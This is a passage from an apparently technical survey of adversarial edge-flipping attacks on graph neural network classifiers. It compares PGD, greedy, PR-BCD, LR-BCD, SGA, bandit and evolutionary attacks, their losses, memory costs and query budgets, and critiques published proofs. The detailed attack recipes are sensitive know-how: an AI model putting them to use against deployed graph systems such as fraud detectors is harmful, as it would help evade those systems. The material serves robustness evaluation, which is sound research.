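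Suppose PGD minimizes the same margin on the same surrogate, again with a step size of 1. At first the margin depends only on class 2, the closest rival, and t–p has the steepest slope, as in the greedy search. But linking t to q or r also reduces the lead over class 2, because it dilutes the words that support the correct label, so these insertions gain weight too. After the first step, t–p has a value of 1, while t–q and t–r each have 0.5. The lead over class 3 has dropped from 6 to 0.22, and the lead over class 2 only from 2 to 1.06, so class 3 is now the closest rival. The slope is now steeper for t–q and t–r than for t–p.

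| | Delete t–a | Insert t–p | Insert t–q | Insert t–r |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| After step 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| After step 2 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The second step removes t–p entirely. A random draw now has a 63% chance of selecting exactly t–q and t–r, and this pair gives t a margin of −1.09. The attack found the route through class 3 because the relaxation allowed each edge to have a weight of one half.

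Xu and colleagues call their method a convex relaxation, and the set of permitted vectors s is convex, but the loss of a GCN is not a convex function of s. Gradient descent can therefore stop at a solution that is not the best one, and the outcome can depend on the starting point and the step size. In *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023) found that PGD sometimes failed to find a damaging solution against a defence called ProGNN, and that restarting from random points could help. They also recommend tuning the number of steps and the learning rate, and report that limiting the size of the gradients sometimes stabilizes the attack. A failed PGD attack may therefore mean only that the attacker chose poor settings.

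Greedy search has practical advantages too. Every intermediate graph is a real graph, so there is no relaxation gap. Mujkanovic and colleagues also point out that a greedy attack with a budget of 20 provides the attacks for all smaller budgets. For example, its first five flips are the attack for Δ = 5. PGD has to start again for each budget because its best pair of flips may not be part of its best set of three.

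PGD with the settings of Xu and colleagues takes 200 gradient computations and 20 runs of the model, whatever the budget Δ. A greedy attack that recomputes the gradient after each flip needs one gradient computation per flip, or 271 for a global budget of 5% on Cora. Memory is a more serious limit because the global attack, like the dense version of GradArgmax, has a variable for every pair of nodes. Hou and colleagues could not run ordinary PGD on OGB-arXiv, so they used PR-BCD, which handles only part of the matrix at a time.

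Mujkanovic and colleagues compared several attacks on a GCN and seven defended models, using Cora-ML and Citeseer and giving the attacker full knowledge of each model. Among evasion attacks, PGD was generally the strongest for global budgets. For single targets, a greedy brute-force attack was usually the strongest, ahead of PGD and Nettack. At each step, it runs the victim model on every possible flip and makes the most damaging one.

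The small budgets of local attacks are a likely reason. Greedy search has few combinations to miss when it makes only a few flips, and testing each flip on the real model avoids errors from gradients and relaxation. At Δ = 1 there are no combinations to miss, and in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues, PGD caused a fixed GCN on Cora to misclassify 29.3% of targets, almost the same as Nettack's 29.6%. When an attack spreads hundreds of flips over a graph, testing every candidate in every round takes much more computation. An early mistake can also affect many later choices, so the ability to revise earlier decisions matters more.

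## Attack losses and methods for large graphs

A global attack has to divide one budget of edge flips among many nodes. Gradient steps put the flips wherever they raise the loss fastest, so the allocation depends on the loss. On a large graph, the attacker also has to avoid storing a value for every pair of nodes. Geisler and colleagues addressed both problems.

### Where each loss spends the budget

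An attacker can't follow the gradient of accuracy, because accuracy changes only when a node crosses the decision boundary, where the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class have equal scores. Attackers therefore maximize a smooth substitute, usually the average cross-entropy over all nodes. On large graphs, Geisler and colleagues often saw cross-entropy rise while accuracy stayed the same. In some runs with a one-layer GCN and a budget of 1% of edges, accuracy fell at first and then recovered almost to its level before the attack, while the loss kept rising.

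The cause is the nodes that the model already mislabels. A node's logit margin m is its classification margin computed from the raw scores before the softmax. With two classes, the node's cross-entropy is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its slope has size 1/(1 + eᵐ), which approaches one as m becomes more negative. Pushing a mislabeled node further into the wrong class therefore keeps raising the loss, although it can't lower accuracy again.

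The Carlini-Wagner loss has a different fault. The attacker maximizes min(−m, 0), which ignores misclassified nodes but has the same slope for every correctly classified node, however large its margin m. In the worst case, the attacker uses the whole budget on confidently classified nodes without changing a single prediction.

Geisler and colleagues propose two replacements:

$$\mathrm{MCE}=\frac{1}{|V^+|}\sum_{i\in V^+}-\log p_{i,y_i},\qquad \text{tanh margin}=\tanh(-m).$$

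Masked cross-entropy (MCE) is cross-entropy averaged over V⁺, the set of nodes the model currently labels correctly. The tanh margin covers all nodes, but it is steepest for nodes near the decision boundary and flattens out on both sides.

Suppose there are two classes and three nodes: one already misclassified (m = −2), one fragile (m = 0.5) and one confident (m = 3). The table gives the size of each loss's gradient with respect to the margin, without the averaging factor, which is the same for all nodes.

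| Loss | Lost, m = −2 | Fragile, m = 0.5 | Confident, m = 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 0 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Tanh margin | 0.07 | 0.79 | 0.01 |

Suppose an attacker can target either a lost node, which is already misclassified with a margin of −2, or a fragile node, which is still classified correctly with a margin of 0.5. The gradient of cross-entropy is more than twice as large for the lost node, while the gradient of the tanh margin is eleven times as large for the fragile node. Whole flips lead to the same choices. If one flip can lower either margin by 1, cross-entropy rises by 0.92 for the lost node and 0.50 for the fragile one, so the attacker pushes the lost node to −3 and accuracy doesn't change. The tanh margin loss rises by 0.03 and 0.92 respectively, so the attacker pushes the fragile node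 to −0.5 and the model misclassifies it.

Geisler and colleagues also prove that a loss is ideal for this purpose if its gradient is zero for misclassified nodes and largest for correctly classified nodes near the boundary. Attacking nodes in order of gradient, largest first, causes as many misclassifications as the budget allows. The proof is an exchange argument, in which replacing a node in the attacker's plan with one closer to the boundary never requires more flips. It assumes that the attacked nodes don't influence each other and that the number of flips a node needs depends only on its margin.

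Neither assumption is exactly true, because an undirected edge affects both nodes it connects and well-connected nodes are harder to attack. But the second is nearly true for small budgets. On Cora-ML, a single flip was enough for each of the 22.9% of nodes with the lowest margins.

### Masking helps greedy attacks more than PGD

The table shows the accuracy of a plain GCN on Cora-ML after attacks with budgets of 1% and 10% of edges. The GCN's parameters stayed fixed, and its clean accuracy was 82.7%. The greedy attack flips one edge at a time, choosing each by its gradient.

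| Loss | Greedy, 1% | PGD, 1% | Greedy, 10% | PGD, 10% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy | 81.4% | 81.5% | 73.6% | 72.0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 81.4% | 81.8% | 70.9% | 75.1% |
| Masked cross-entropy | 79.5% | 80.8% | 64.1% | 73.6% |
| Tanh margin | 80.1% | 79.7% | 65.3% | 66.2% |

At the larger budget, masking doubles the greedy attack's damage, from 9.1 to 18.6 percentage points. With PGD, masking does slightly worse than ordinary cross-entropy.

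The difference comes from PGD's projection, which subtracts the same amount from every flip's weight whenever the attack exceeds its budget. Suppose a node is misclassified when one flip's weight exceeds 0.55. The gradient adds 0.10 to the weight at each step while the node is correctly classified, and the projection subtracts 0.04 at every step. From 0.56, the weight goes to 0.52, 0.58, 0.54, 0.60 and back to 0.56. Each time the node is misclassified, the masked loss stops raising the weight, and the projection lowers it until the node is classified correctly again. When the attacker finally samples discrete flips, nearly half of the samples omit this one. The Carlini-Wagner loss has the same problem.

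With the tanh margin, the gradient is still substantial just past the boundary, so the weight keeps growing until the node is safely misclassified. A greedy attack doesn't need this because it makes whole flips and rarely reverses them.

The choice of loss also changes whether greedy search or PGD is the stronger attack. With cross-entropy, PGD does more damage at a 10% budget, as Xu and colleagues found in 2019. But when each attack uses its best loss, the greedy attack reduces accuracy to 64.1%, compared with 66.2% for PGD. At least on this graph, PGD's earlier advantage depended on a loss that is not the best for either attack. The older PGD results with cross-entropy and Carlini-Wagner losses probably also understate how much accuracy a fixed GCN loses.

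No single loss works best in every setting. When Geisler and colleagues applied PGD's flips to a model with their Soft Median defence, which gives outlying neighbours less weight, cross-entropy did slightly more damage than the tanh margin. With large budgets on undirected graphs, the choice of loss had less effect on which nodes were attacked.

#### Attacks on a single node

When only one node is under attack, the attacker can't waste the budget on another. With two classes, all these losses are functions of the same margin, so by the chain rule

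$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial A_{uv}}=\frac{d\mathcal L}{dm}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial A_{uv}}.$$

The first factor is the same for every candidate edge, so it doesn't affect which edge ranks highest. The choice of loss still matters in a few cases. The masked and Carlini-Wagner losses have zero gradient once the node is misclassified, so an attack that uses them can't use its remaining budget to make the wrong label more secure. With more than two classes, cross-entropy depends on the scores of all the wrong classes, while a margin depends only on the highest-scoring one. Geisler and colleagues use the logit margin for local attacks.

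### The memory cost of a dense attack

PGD and other dense gradient attacks need too much memory for large graphs because they need a value for every pair of nodes. The table compares the size of the full adjacency matrix, at four bytes per entry, with the size of a sparse edge list. Products is a graph of Amazon products, and Papers100M is a citation network.

| Graph | Nodes | Full matrix | List of edges |
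|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora-ML | 2,810 | 31.6 MB | 0.3 MB |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 1.56 GB | 1.8 MB |
| OGB-arXiv | 169,343 | 115 GB | 23 MB |
| Products | 2,449,029 | 24 TB | 2.5 GB |
| Papers100M | 111,059,956 | 49 PB | 32 GB |

An attack needs far more memory than the matrix alone, because computing a gradient requires storing intermediate results. Geisler and colleagues estimate the total for PubMed at about 20 GB, more than many graphics cards have. Their estimates rise to about 1 TB for a global PGD attack on OGB-arXiv and about an exabyte (a million terabytes) for traditional methods on Papers100M.

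The final attack changes at most Δ pairs, so nearly all the values in a dense attack end up as zero, and the attacker only needs to store the pairs still worth considering. Storing only the existing edges, however, would rule out insertions, as it does for GradArgmax.

### PR-BCD: searching a random block of pairs

Projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD) applies PGD to a small, changing sample of pairs. Its name comes from coordinate descent, a method that optimizes a few variables at a time and leaves the others unchanged. The attack works as follows:

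1. Draw a block of b pairs of nodes at random, and give each possible flip a weight of almost zero.
2. Run the model on the graph with these fractional flips, and compute the gradient of the loss for the pairs in the block.
3. Take a gradient step, then project the weights back onto the budget, as in PGD.
4. Keep the pairs that still have weight, and replace the others with new random pairs. If more than half of the block still has weight, drop the weakest pairs so that half of the block is new.
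5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds, then stop replacing pairs and fine-tune the weights with a shrinking step size.
6. Turn the weights into whole flips.

In the earlier projection example, with four pairs and a budget of one flip, the weights after projection were (0.633, 0.333, 0.033, 0). More than half of the pairs have nonzero weight, so PR-BCD keeps the first two and replaces the last two, even though the third has a weight of 0.033.

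PR-BCD also changes PGD's final sampling step. It builds the first candidate graph from the Δ flips with the largest weights and samples the others at random. This guarantees at least one permitted graph, whatever the random samples produce.

The extra memory grows with the block size b instead of the square of the number of nodes. The block must be larger than the budget because it has to hold all the flips at the end. With a block of 10 million pairs, a global attack on OGB-arXiv used 4.3 GB, compared with an estimated 1 TB for PGD.

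The running time is less clear. Geisler and colleagues state that training a model on OGB-arXiv and attacking it with 500 rounds took less than two minutes. But their appendix gives 1.55 seconds per round, or about 13 minutes for the attack alone. They say the appendix figures include preparation and post-processing, and they describe the resulting difference as slight. Either time is practical for testing a model.

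#### How large the block has to be

PR-BCD never examines most node pairs in a large graph. OGB-arXiv has 14.3 billion pairs, so a block of 10 million covers 0.07% of them. Even if the attack replaced the whole block in each of its 400 search rounds, it would cover at most 28%. On Products, the same settings would cover at most 0.13%.

The attack can still work if it finds a flip nearly as damaging as the best one. Suppose one pair in a thousand meets that standard. A block of 10,000 pairs then contains about ten of them, and the chance that it contains none is less than 1 in 20,000. The assumption is plausible for insertions, since many nodes with similar words can serve equally well as a new neighbour. It is less plausible for deletions, because a particular edge has no substitute and may never enter the block.

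Geisler and colleagues tested PR-BCD with different block sizes and a budget of 10% of edges. On small graphs, it performed about as well as dense PGD, and sometimes better, over a wide range of block sizes. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, but running the attack for more rounds improved the results. This suggests that PR-BCD keeps harmful pairs once it finds them.

Erdogan, Geisler and Günnemann (2023), in *Poisoning × Evasion*, found a similar pattern with a budget of 5% of edges and 125 rounds. Very small blocks weakened the attack, and larger blocks helped little more once the attack could cover a large part of the matrix. A failed PR-BCD attack on a large graph may therefore mean only that the block was too small or the search too short.

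Erdogan and colleagues also show that a global budget means little unless the number of nodes under attack is also given. When they kept the budget at 5% of edges and reduced the test set to very few nodes, the accuracy of a fixed GCN fell to zero. With 10% of Cora's nodes in the test set, accuracy dropped from 78% to 41%. If the budget counts each undirected edge once, 5% is about 264 flips for 271 test nodes, or roughly one per node. In Geisler and colleagues' experiments on Cora-ML, where most nodes were test nodes, a 5% budget lowered accuracy only from 82.7% to 70.4%.

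### GR-BCD: the greedy variant

Greedy randomized block coordinate descent (GR-BCD) also draws random blocks, but it makes whole flips immediately. In each round, it computes the gradient for the current block, flips the pairs with the highest scores, and draws a new block. The attacker sets the number of flips per round in advance. Geisler and colleagues spread them evenly, so a budget of 5,000 flips over 500 rounds would mean ten per round. An ordinary greedy attack makes one flip per round, so it would need 5,000 rounds.

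GR-BCD needs no projection or step size, and its block only has to hold the flips for one round instead of the whole budget. But a poor early flip usually stays in the graph. The cost of this depends on the victim. The table gives accuracies on Cora-ML with the attacks computed directly on each model:

| Victim | Budget | GR-BCD | PR-BCD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain GCN | 10% | 61.9% | 63.5% |
| Plain GCN | 25% | 47.5% | 47.8% |
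| Soft Median defence | 10% | 74.9% | 69.0% |
| Soft Median defence | 25% | 69.2% | 61.5% |

GR-BCD, the greedy variant, is slightly more effective than PR-BCD against the plain GCN, but PR-BCD does considerably more damage to the defended model. A defender who tested only GR-BCD would overestimate that model's accuracy under attack by 6 to 8 points. Geisler and colleagues attribute GR-BCD's weaker result on the defended model to its slow learning, since it rarely reverses a flip.

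### The largest graphs attacked

The largest global attack by Geisler and colleagues was on Products, a graph with 2.4 million nodes. Changing about 2% of the edges pushed accuracy below 60%, the level of a neural network that ignores the edges. At this size, the main obstacle is the victim model's memory use. Training a three-layer GCN on Products takes almost 30 GB, so they used a 32 GB card and saved memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them when calculating the gradient.

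They took local attacks further, to the 111 million nodes of Papers100M. The victim there was not a GCN but PPRGo, a network designed for very large graphs. A GCN with several layers has to collect a target's neighbours, their neighbours and so on, which can soon include much of the graph. PPRGo instead computes one weighted sum over the nodes most relevant to the target. The weights come from personalized PageRank: a node's weight is the probability that a random walk from the target ends there, if the walk stops with probability α at each step. In matrix form,

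$$\Pi=\alpha\big[I-(1-\alpha)D^{-1}A\big]^{-1},$$

where D is the diagonal matrix of node degrees. PPRGo keeps only the k largest weights in each row.

Every flip changes these weights, and recomputing the inverse for each step of an attack would be impossible at this scale. But changing the target's incoming edges alters only one row of D⁻¹A. If δ is the change in row i, the Sherman-Morrison formula, which updates an inverse after a change of this kind, gives the new weights directly:

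$$\Pi'_i=\Pi_i+\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\Pi_{ii}\,\delta\,\Pi}{\alpha-(1-\alpha)\,\delta\,\Pi_{:i}}.$$

Here Π_i is row i and Π_{:i} is column i. Geisler and colleagues give an equivalent formula, but their printed definition of the change omits a factor of −(1 − α). The expression is differentiable, so the attacker can run PR-BCD on PPRGo itself, without a surrogate. Because each row has at most k weights, the amount of computation depends on b and k but not on the number of nodes.

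An attack on Papers100M used blocks of 2,500 pairs, 30 rounds and less than 3 GB of graphics memory. The appendix lists 15 seconds per round, so attacking one target takes about seven minutes. About 90% of attacks on undefended PPRGo succeeded with a budget of a quarter of the target's degree. This shows that a graph's size doesn't protect its nodes, but not how well a GCN would resist attacks on the same graph.

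Newer tests do not always use larger graphs. The 2026 benchmark by Ngo and colleagues includes both PR-BCD and SGA, but its largest graph, OGB-arXiv, has less than a tenth as many nodes as Products.

### SGA: searching near the target

A local attacker can also save memory by choosing the candidates deliberately instead of at random. The Simplified Gradient-based Attack (SGA) of Li and colleagues uses the same linear surrogate as Nettack, Â²XW, also known as SGC. The target's scores then depend only on nodes within two steps, so SGA extracts only that part of the graph. It keeps the original node degrees, so the target's scores are exactly the same as on the full graph.

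This subgraph contains the edges that the attacker might delete, but few useful nodes to connect the target to. SGA therefore finds the most probable wrong class for the target and computes the gradient for a new edge between the target and each node in that class. It keeps the Δ nodes with the largest gradients, then works like FGA. When a new edge brings more nodes within two steps of the target, SGA adds them to the subgraph.

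Li and colleagues measured the average time needed to compute a direct attack on one target, with a budget equal to its degree:

| Graph | Dense GradArgmax | Nettack | SGA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Citeseer | 0.188 s | 0.722 s | 0.006 s |
| Cora | 0.297 s | 1.151 s | 0.011 s |
| PubMed | 13.856 s | 39.526 s | 0.020 s |
| Reddit | – | – | 12.236 s |

On PubMed, SGA was almost 2,000 times as fast as Nettack. It stored 4 KB of graph data, compared with 769 KB for Nettack and 1.5 GB for GradArgmax. Neither Nettack nor GradArgmax could handle Reddit, a graph of 232,965 nodes with about 100 edges per node. SGA was much slower on Reddit because the high degree makes the target's two-step neighbourhood larger and raises the budget to about 100 flips. Large neighbourhoods also limited Geisler and colleagues on Products, where a surrogate that used nodes up to four steps away typically needed more than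 32 GB of memory.

SGA also divides the surrogate's scores by 5 before the softmax. Li and colleagues found that the surrogate was often so confident that probabilities rounded to zero or one and the gradients vanished. This happens only because of rounding. SGA's loss is the difference between two log-probabilities, which equals the difference between the raw scores, so dividing by 5 makes every gradient five times smaller without changing the gradients' ranking. An attacker could avoid the problem by computing the loss from the raw scores.

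The restriction to one wrong class is more serious. In the earlier three-class example, the closest wrong class was class 2, but the successful two-flip attacks linked the target to nodes of class 3. SGA would consider linking the target only to p, the one node of class 2. Adding that link and deleting the target's edge to node a leaves a margin of 0.50, and no other useful flip remains. SGA would therefore fail at any budget, whereas Nettack succeeds with three flips.

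Li and colleagues measured accuracy on retrained models, so their results measure poisoning. For fixed models, Geisler and colleagues compared SGA with a local version of PR-BCD that samples only the target's possible edges. The table gives the share of successful attacks on Cora-ML.

| Budget, share of degree | GCN, PR-BCD | GCN, SGA | SGC, PR-BCD | SGC, SGA |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 38% | 36% | 45% | 37% |
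| 50% | 65% | 51% | 57% | 43% |
| 100% | 96% | 82% | 97% | 95% |

PR-BCD computed its flips on the victim itself, while SGA always used SGC. This advantage could explain PR-BCD's lead on the GCN, but PR-BCD also led when the victim was SGC. Geisler and colleagues suggest that SGA did worse because it restricts which edges it can choose. The reported errors are 4 to 5 points for most of these rates, so the difference on the GCN at the smallest budget means little.

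The comparison also provides little evidence about random sampling. PR-BCD drew blocks of 10,000 here, but a target in Cora-ML has only 2,809 possible edges, so nearly all of them were in the block from the start and the method was in effect ordinary PGD.

### LR-BCD: a limit for every node

Locally constrained randomized block coordinate descent (LR-BCD), from *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, adds a budget for each node to PR-BCD's global budget and replaces the projection with the greedy pass described earlier.

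Suppose that the global budget is 2, each node has a budget of 1, and three flips, u–v, u–w and x–y, have weights of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6. The pass accepts u–v in full, which leaves node u with a budget of 0.1, so it reduces u–w to 0.1. It then accepts x–y in full. To produce the final graph, LR-BCD makes the same pass but counts each flip as one. It accepts u–v, rejects u–w because u has no budget left, and accepts x–y. Since all the budgets are whole numbers, the result contains only whole flips and stays within every limit. Sorting the block takes the most computation, so LR-BCD scales in the same way as PR-BCD.

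In the experiments, each node's budget is half its degree, rounded down, so a node with one edge can't gain or lose any, and a node with two or three edges can take part in only one flip. The table shows the accuracy of a fixed GCN on test nodes that were absent from training. The global budget is a percentage of half the test nodes' total degree, so that test sets of different sizes can be compared.

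| Graph | Clean | LR-BCD, 10% | PR-BCD, 10% | LR-BCD, 25% | PR-BCD, 25% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora | 79.9% | 60.8% | 59.1% | 47.9% | 44.1% |
| Cora-ML | 82.5% | 59.2% | 57.4% | 48.5% | 38.0% |
| Citeseer | 72.0% | 54.7% | 51.7% | 45.3% | 38.0% |
| PubMed | 77.4% | 60.4% | 54.0% | 52.8% | 39.3% |
| Squirrel | 42.0% | 20.1% | 12.1% | 15.8% | 6.9% |

With the smaller budget, the local limits make little difference on Cora, Cora-ML and Citeseer, so most of the damage doesn't require rewriting whole neighbourhoods. The limits matter more at a 25% budget, where LR-BCD leaves accuracy on Cora-ML 10.5 points higher than PR-BCD does. PR-BCD's success at that budget comes partly from changing so many edges around a single node that its original label may no longer be correct. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* cites earlier work on artificial graphs in which changing more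 edges than a node originally had usually changed its correct label.

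## Attacks that query the victim model

Gradient attacks need the parameters of the victim or of a surrogate. An attacker without either can still flip some edges, query the victim for a new classification of the target, and use the result to choose the next flips. Some services return a probability for every class, while others return only the predicted label.

In the four-node graph from the earlier sections, the target t has a margin of 1 before any flips, which corresponds to a probability of 0.73 for the correct class. Inserting t–z lowers the probability to 0.59, so an attacker who sees probabilities knows that this flip helps. No single flip changes the label of t, so an attacker who sees only labels gets the same answer for each one. Two of the three possible pairs of flips do change the label, but this attacker has to find them by trial and error.

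On Cora, a direct attacker with a budget of one flip could try all 2,707 candidates and would find any flip that works, even if the model returns only labels. With two flips there are 3.7 million pairs, and the attacker can't tell from labels which pairs came close. If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can search greedily, choosing one flip per round. Five rounds of testing every candidate, as in the brute-force attack of Mujkanovic and colleagues, take about 13,500 queries. The attacks below are designed to work with fewer queries or less informative outputs.

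### Learning which edges to flip

The reinforcement-learning attack of Dai and colleagues, RL-S2V, needs only labels. It trains an agent that changes a graph one edge at a time:

- The state is the partly altered graph together with the target node.
- An action is one edge flip, which the agent chooses in two steps, one for each end of the edge.
- The reward is +1 if the victim mislabels the target after the last flip and −1 if it doesn't. All earlier flips earn zero. If the victim returns probabilities, its loss can serve as the reward instead.

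Choosing the ends separately saves a great deal of computation. On Cora, the agent only has to score 2,708 nodes for the first end and as many again for the second, instead of every pair. It uses two functions that estimate the final reward:

$$Q_1(s_t,u)=\max_v Q_2(s_t,u,v),\qquad Q_2(s_t,u,v)=r_t+\max_{u'}Q_1(s_{t+1},u').$$

Q₁ gives the value of starting an edge at node u, assuming the agent then picks the best node for the other end. Q₂ gives the value of the complete flip, assuming the agent makes the best choices afterwards. Training adjusts both functions until their estimates agree with the rewards.

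Both functions are small graph neural networks. They score a node from its features, its surroundings and the target's neighbourhood, using the same parameters for all targets. The agent can therefore apply what it learns on some targets to others, without any queries for those.

RL-S2V can both add and delete edges, but the node-classification experiments used only the single-deletion tests described earlier. On the targets used for training, RL-S2V lowered the accuracy of a fixed GCN to 62.7% on Citeseer, 71.2% on Cora and 72.8% on PubMed. Each figure is within one percentage point of the accuracy after the best possible deletion. The next table gives accuracies on new targets, for which the agent made no queries.

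| Graph | No attack | Random deletion | RL-S2V | Best deletion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Citeseer | 72.6% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 62.6% |
| Cora | 80.2% | 78.4% | 75.0% | 70.8% |
| PubMed | 80.4% | 79.0% | 74.0% | 71.0% |
| Finance | 91.9% | 90.8% | 89.1% | 88.9% |

On the citation graphs, the RL-S2V agent caused between 55% and 68% of the possible damage to new targets. It did better on Finance, a graph with 8.1 million edges that covers one day of transactions at an online retailer, where the GCN classifies transactions as normal or abnormal. Deleting one edge per target lowered accuracy on the 812 training targets from 88.7% to 85.4%. That is about 26 extra errors, compared with 28 for the best possible deletions. On 800 new targets, the agent caused about 22 of a possible 24 extra errors. On the training targets, it also did more damage than GradArgmax, which had access to the victim's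 gradients.

An attacker could usually match RL-S2V's results on the training targets without any learning. A node in a citation graph usually has few edges within two steps, so the attacker could delete each in turn, read the label, and choose the best deletion. RL-S2V is more useful on new targets, but Dai and colleagues don't report how many queries the training took.

The RL-S2V paper also tested a genetic algorithm that needs the victim model's output probabilities. The algorithm evaluated 100 candidate graphs in each of 10 rounds, or about 1,000 evaluations per target. Its results on the training targets were within about one point of RL-S2V's on all four graphs.

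### The bandit attack

The bandit attack of Wang and colleagues needs probabilities, but no training beforehand. The name comes from bandit problems, in which a player learns only the payoff of the option just tried. Here an option is a set of flips to the target's own edges. As in PGD, each possible flip has a weight, but the attacker has to estimate the gradient from queries:

1. Start with a weight vector w of zeros.
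2. Draw a random direction u of length one, and move a small distance δ to w + δu.
3. Turn the Δ largest entries into whole flips and query the victim.
4. Compute the Carlini-Wagner loss L from the returned probabilities, and estimate the gradient as ĝ = (N/δ)Lu, where N is the number of nodes.
5. Subtract ηĝ from w, where η is the step size, and project the result onto a shrunken copy of the permitted set.
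6. Return to step 2 until the T queries are used up, then output the last set of flips.

The estimate relies on averaging. Suppose there is one possible flip, with a weight of 0.5, and δ is 0.1. The loss is 0.3 at a weight of 0.4 and 0.1 at a weight of 0.6. The direction is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The estimate is 0.1/0.1 = 1 for +1 and −0.3/0.1 = −3 for −1. Neither is close to the true slope, but their average, −1, is the slope between the two points. An attacker can therefore average many noisy queries to get a usable direction, without testing every edge separately.

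#### What the regret bound guarantees

Regret is the total loss over all T queries minus the total for an attacker who used the best set of flips every time. Wang and colleagues state that it grows no faster than $\sqrt N\,T^{3/4}$, so the average gap per query shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt N/T^{1/4}$. This bound on the average does not guarantee that the last set of flips, which the attack returns, is close to the best. The proof also assumes a convex loss, and the loss of a GCN is not convex.

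Even on those terms, the bound is uninformative at realistic query counts. A margin between probabilities lies between −1 and 1, so the gap can never exceed 2. With a constant of at least 3.4, the bound on the average gap is at least 67 for Cora and 50 queries. It would take at least 66 million queries for the bound to fall below 2.

The proof has a more basic problem with rounding. It sets the step size to δR/(N√T) − δ, where R is the radius of a ball containing all permitted weight vectors. With five flips, R can be as small as √5, which makes the step size negative. If the step size is positive, the proof's bound on the rounding error doesn't shrink from one query to the next, so the total bound grows in proportion to T and the guarantee fails.

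#### Results and a doubt about the gradient estimate

The experiments used 100 correctly classified targets per graph on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, with a fixed GCN or SGC as the victim. The default was 50 queries and five flips. Each flip also counted for a random amount between 1 and 5 toward a limit of 25, which five flips can never exceed. More than 80% of the attacks succeeded. RL-S2V, with its reward changed to the same loss, succeeded in at most 80% of attacks and needed 1.5 to 3 times as many queries for comparable success.

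Another baseline, ZOO, estimates the gradient by testing every possible edge separately. According to Wang and colleagues, it needs 2N queries per round, or 5,416 on Cora. It can't complete one round with 50 queries, so its weaker results are poor evidence of how well the method works.

The gradient estimate probably doesn't explain the bandit attack's success. The published settings are η = 10⁻⁴ and δ = 10⁻⁶, which on Cora give a step of length 270,800 × L. The projection caps each flip's weight at 0.3 and the sum of the weights at 1.5, so after such a step it normally leaves five flips at 0.3 and all others at zero. The next random direction changes each weight by less than 10⁻⁶, too little to change which five are largest. The victim model's output therefore doesn't depend on the direction, and the estimate contains no information about the gradient.

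As printed, the algorithm replaces its five flips with five random ones after every failed query. If the loss cannot fall below zero, the algorithm stops changing its flips once the target is misclassified. It would then be a random search that ends at the first success. Such a search can work well. If a random set of five flips has a 3.2% chance of making the victim misclassify the target, 50 independent tries succeed 80% of the time. The random baseline in the experiments did worse, but Wang and colleagues don't explain whether it kept the best of its 50 tries. Their released code may also differ from the printed algorithm.

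### Evolutionary search

The attack in *EvA*, a 2026 conference paper, returns to the genetic algorithm and does much more damage than earlier attacks that used it. It starts with 1,024 random sets of flips and queries the victim with each. It then compares the sets in random pairs, combines parts of the winners into new sets, and randomly replaces about 1% of the flips in the new sets. It repeats this process for 500 generations.

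Two changes account for most of the improvement over the 2018 version. Each replacement flip must involve a node under attack that the victim still labels correctly, so the attack doesn't waste flips on nodes the victim already misclassifies. The attack also ranks sets of flips by the victim's accuracy instead of by cross-entropy. On Cora-ML with a budget of 5%, ranking by cross-entropy left a GCN at 72.5% accuracy, while ranking by accuracy left it at 53.0%.

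The attacker can compute accuracy from the victim's predicted labels, so this global attack works without probabilities, but it requires the correct labels of the attacked nodes. The next table compares the attack with PR-BCD, which used the victim's gradients. Both targeted a fixed GCN with a clean accuracy of 81.1%. The budget is a share of the edges at the attacked nodes, which made up a tenth of the graph.

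| Budget | Evolutionary attack | PR-BCD |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2% | 69.0% | 73.2% |
| 5% | 53.0% | 66.5% |
| 10% | 42.0% | 58.5% |
| 20% | 35.4% | 47.2% |

At a 5% budget, the search does nearly twice as much damage as PR-BCD, even though it has less information about the victim. The gradient that PR-BCD uses predicts the joint effect of many flips poorly, whereas the search can measure that effect exactly by querying the model.

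However, the results depend on the size of the graph. On OGB-arXiv with a 1% budget, the basic search left accuracy at 66.9%, slightly higher than the 66.3% after PR-BCD. Splitting the attacked nodes into groups and attacking one group after another lowered accuracy to 61.1%.

Labels are not enough to guide the evolutionary attack when it has only one target. Accuracy on one node is either zero or one, so the search cannot rank the sets of flips that fail. The single-target version therefore uses the tanh margin, which requires the model's scores. PR-BCD did better with one flip, but the evolutionary attack did better with two or more. With up to ten flips on Cora-ML, the evolutionary attack failed on two nodes, compared with 16 for PR-BCD.

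### The cost in queries

The table below compares the three attacks. The number of evaluations for the evolutionary attack is the population size times the number of generations.

| Attack | Answers needed | Queries | Budget | Result on a fixed GCN |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| RL-S2V | labels | not reported | one deletion per target | Cora accuracy falls from 81.0% to 71.2% |
| Bandit | probabilities | 50 per target | five flips per target | over 80% of targets misclassified |
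| Evolutionary, global | labels | about 512,000 in total | 5% of edges at attacked nodes | Cora-ML accuracy falls from 81.1% to 53.0% |

The evolutionary attack can merge its whole population of altered graphs into one large graph and evaluate them all in a single run of the model. This makes it fast for someone testing their own model, but a remote service would still have to classify 512,000 altered graphs, which would take about six days at one per second. *EvA* acknowledges that so many evaluations can be unrealistic for some attackers.

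Even 50 queries can be hard to make, depending on how the victim model receives its graph. If the attacker can upload any graph, a query takes little effort. On a social network, the attacker would have to create the links, wait for a new prediction and then remove them. Fifty queries with five flips each could mean 250 trial flips to one account's links, though the final attack contains only five. The budget Δ doesn't count these trial flips, but the operator could notice them.

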